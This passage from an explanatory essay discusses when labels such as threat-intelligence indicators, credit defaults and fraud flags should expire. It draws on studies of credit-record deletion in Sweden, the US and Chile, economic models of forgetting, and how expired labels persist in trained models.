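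A label's expiry therefore has to be timed from the last independent evidence. MISP comes close, because a new sighting of a threat resets its score to the base value, while copying the listing need not. But intrusion-detection systems can load addresses from MISP and report sightings automatically. If an honest business takes over a listed address, a visit to its website could count as a sighting. The visit shows only that somebody used the address, so harmless traffic could renew the listing. The MISP project said in 2019 that it planned to add false-positive sightings and more control over these resets.

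Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time* recommends that publishers state when somebody last confirmed that an entry was active. A provenance record needs to list this date separately from the date of issue and identify the evidence, so that a recipient can tell whether a bank's warning in September is based on new evidence or on the same forty orders from March. If a label has no evidence date, the recipient should use the oldest date it can trace. Firms would then have a reason to supply the date, since leaving it out would make their warnings look older.

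New evidence should also count only for the claim it supports. If Petrie ships late because a lender refused her, the resulting disputes are recent and real, but they are evidence only of late deliveries, so they shouldn't restart the fraud flag's expiry period.

The drawback of this rule is that correct flags fade too, because a firm that blocks a real thief gets no further evidence. When a flag fades, the firm could set a small payment limit and watch more closely instead of granting full access. That would give Petrie a chance to prove the flag wrong, while a thief might still reveal himself.

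### What happened when records disappeared

When the law sets the date a record disappears, researchers can estimate the record's effect, because the person did nothing to cause the change. The clearest evidence that a label itself does harm comes from Sweden. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016) uses a change in how the country's credit registries counted three years. Before October 2003, the registries deleted records of missed payments on the last day of the third year. Afterwards, they deleted each record exactly three years after it was made.

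Someone who missed a payment in February 2001 therefore carried the mark for about eight months less than someone who missed one in February 2000. That duration hardly changed for people who missed payments late in the year, so they served as a comparison group to account for economic trends. Everyone in the study had borrowed from a pawnshop.

People whose mark disappeared early were about 3 percentage points more likely to have a job that year. In the published version, Bos and colleagues estimate that an extra year with the mark lowered annual earnings by $1,000, four times as much as it lowered credit.

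The pattern suggests that employers were rejecting people because of the mark. Employers could see only whether an applicant had missed any payments, while banks could see how many. Removing the mark increased borrowing only for people with many missed payments, but it increased employment about equally for people with few and many. Their spouses' incomes didn't change, though they probably would have if easier credit had helped the household find work.

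American bankruptcy records had very different effects. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2016) compared two kinds of bankruptcy. In Chapter 13, people repay part of their debts under a plan, and the bureaus remove the record after seven years. In Chapter 7, a court cancels most debts sooner, and the record stays for ten years. The study used credit data on about 300,000 people and tax data on 3.5 million to track what happened at year seven, when only Chapter 13 filers lost the record.

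Credit scores rose by 9 points immediately. Three years after the removal, card limits were $1,328 higher, compared with an average of $2,784 before it, and balances were $781 higher. Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* describes similar results for car loans, with lower interest rates and more lending. But Dobbie and colleagues found almost no effect on work, ruling out increases of more than 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.4% in earnings.

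They then tested what the deleted records would still have predicted. Among people with similar credit scores, those with a recently removed bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years than people who had never filed, whose rate was 19.3%. For mortgages, the gap was 11.1 points, compared with a rate of 11.7% for those who had never filed. The extra borrowing that the removal allowed could explain some of these gaps. The records hardly predicted whether people would keep their jobs, so deleting them took useful information from lenders but almost none from employers.

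Dobbie and colleagues think the mark mattered more in Sweden because missed payments are much rarer there, so having one looks worse. Bos and colleagues point out that the Swedish records were only three to four years old. Both explanations fit the results.

Musto's earlier study of Chapter 7 bankruptcies also suggests that deletion can mislead lenders. It followed about 44,000 filers and 20,000 non-filers. After the bankruptcy record was removed at ten years, filers who had the best scores beforehand overtook another 19% of the population, and their card limits rose by about $1,800. Filers with the lowest scores gained almost nothing. By April 1996, filers whose records had been removed scored 6 points above what their earlier scores predicted, but by September 1997 they scored 8 points below that prediction and had more debt and late payments. Musto concludes that they had received too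 much credit.

Dobbie and colleagues found no such harm within three years, and neither did another study they cite, so Musto's long-term result may not apply more widely. None of the American results suggests that a bankruptcy record reinforces itself by causing new defaults. If it did, removing the record should have made later defaults less common. The Peruvian downgrade study is better evidence for that kind of harm, though it is tentative.

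### The economic case for forgetting

Economists have also argued for deleting accurate records. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, model a market in which sellers can change from good to bad and back. After each sale, the buyer leaves accurate feedback. If p is the probability that a seller is good, and m is the share of good sellers in the whole market, then between sales

dp/dt = φ(m − p),

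where φ (phi) is how quickly sellers change. Old feedback gradually becomes uninformative, and p moves toward the market average. It never rises above that average for a seller whose last feedback was bad.

Suppose a good product is worth twice what it costs to make and a bad one is worth nothing. Buyers will then pay enough to cover the cost only if they think the seller is at least 50% likely to be good. If only 40% of sellers are good, a seller with one bad record can never get back to that level. The seller makes no more sales and so gets no new feedback, even after becoming good again. Every seller turns bad at some point, so with permanent records this selective labels problem eventually shuts down the whole market.

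Deleting records can prevent this, but it matters which ones. Suppose 40 of 100 sellers are good, and 30 of the bad ones have visible bad records. Among the 70 sellers without a bad record, 57% are good, so buyers will try them. If 20 of the good sellers also have visible good records, only 20 of the 50 sellers with no visible record are good, which brings the share back to 40%, and nobody will try a newcomer. When the average seller is poor, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo therefore recommend keeping bad records for a fairly long time and deleting good ones quickly. Many rules work when the average is high.

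Elul and Gottardi reached the opposite conclusion in 2015, that credit records should drop defaults and keep repayments forever. In their model, which belongs to a literature on effort, a borrower whose record is already ruined has little reputation to protect, so deleting the default restores a reason to repay.

The choice between the two depends on why people get bad records. Permanent records do more harm by leaving evidence missing if quality changes by itself, and by reducing motivation if people can control their quality. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, feedback is always correct. If labels can be false, there is another reason to forget them, because an innocent person gains nothing from an accurate record that they were a suspect.

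### Who pays for forgetting

The main objection to expiring labels is that old ones can still indicate real risks. The Munich court OLG München found in its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 05.08.2025* (2025) that a settled default still significantly raises the risk of another one three years later. Dobbie and colleagues' results for mortgages also support this objection.

When lenders can no longer see past defaults, they may charge more to borrowers who never defaulted. Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers have a past default and a 30% risk of another, while the other 80 have a 5% risk. If a law deletes all records of past defaults and the lender can't tell the two groups apart, it has to treat everyone as a 10% risk. The predicted risk falls by two-thirds for people who defaulted and doubles for people who never did.

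The increase won't be the same for every borrower with a clean record if the lender has other information. Suppose 30 of the borrowers have low incomes and short credit histories, and 15 of them have defaulted, compared with 5 of the other 70. The lender would now predict a risk of 17.5% for everyone in the first group and 6.8% for everyone in the second. Borrowers with clean records were previously rated at 5%, so the increase is much larger for those in the first group.

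In 2012, Chile's government made credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues compared people whose predicted cost to lenders rose after the deletion with people whose predicted cost fell. The predicted cost rose most for poorer people who had not defaulted and had little borrowing history. People whose predicted cost rose borrowed about 6% less, and those whose predicted cost fell borrowed about 12% more. Total borrowing fell by 3.5% because the first group did much more of the borrowing.

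In Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Zimmerman, one of the researchers, says that such "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help." That conclusion is too broad for limits that apply to everyone after a fixed number of years, because Chile deleted a very large number of records at once, including recent ones, which are more informative than seven-year-old ones. Chile's case is still a good reason to ask who else will look riskier before choosing a shorter limit.

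A model can also infer a deleted fact from the remaining data. For example, if all of a 50-year-old's accounts are less than ten years old, one possible reason is an earlier bankruptcy. A lender can test for this by training a separate model to predict the deleted record from the other data. If its predictions are usually right, deletion has changed little for the people it was supposed to help, and people with similar data but no such record are now suspected too. The American results suggest that credit scores did not reflect all of the deleted information, since the removed bankruptcies still predicted late payments among people with similar scores. More capable models may recover more of it.

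### Expired labels in trained models

Letting Petrie's flag expire, like correcting it, doesn't change the fraud detector that already trained on it. If a firm trains on labels up to seven years old and then uses the model for three years, a label can influence decisions ten years after it was made. A time limit on labels therefore also requires a limit on how long a model can go without retraining.

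The firm can also reduce the weight of old training examples, but this doesn't correct a systematic error by itself. Suppose the detector learned from 100 shops like Petrie's, of which 60 had fraud flags and only 30 were fraudulent. Halving the weight of all 100 still gives a fraud rate of 60%, because the true and false flags lose weight equally. The firm needs new cases from a source that doesn't rely on the flags. If investigators check another 100 similar shops and find 30 fraudulent, the estimate falls to 45% when old and new cases count equally. It falls to 40% if the old cases have half weight, and to 33% if they have one-eighth.

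If the new labels come from the old detector instead, decay can make matters worse, as deleting old records did in the urn simulation of police patrols. When a model relabels old cases in a training set, the new labels are dated to the relabeling, so they get full weight even though nobody has looked at the cases again. A firm therefore has to keep the evidence date with each example it copies into the training data.

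Expired labels are harder to remove from large language models, because developers rarely retrain the models and unlearning provides only weak guarantees that a label is gone. A developer can instead keep labels about named people out of the training data and have the model look them up in a database. Once a label expires from the database, the model's next answer will not include it, unless the label also appears in other text the model was trained on or given.
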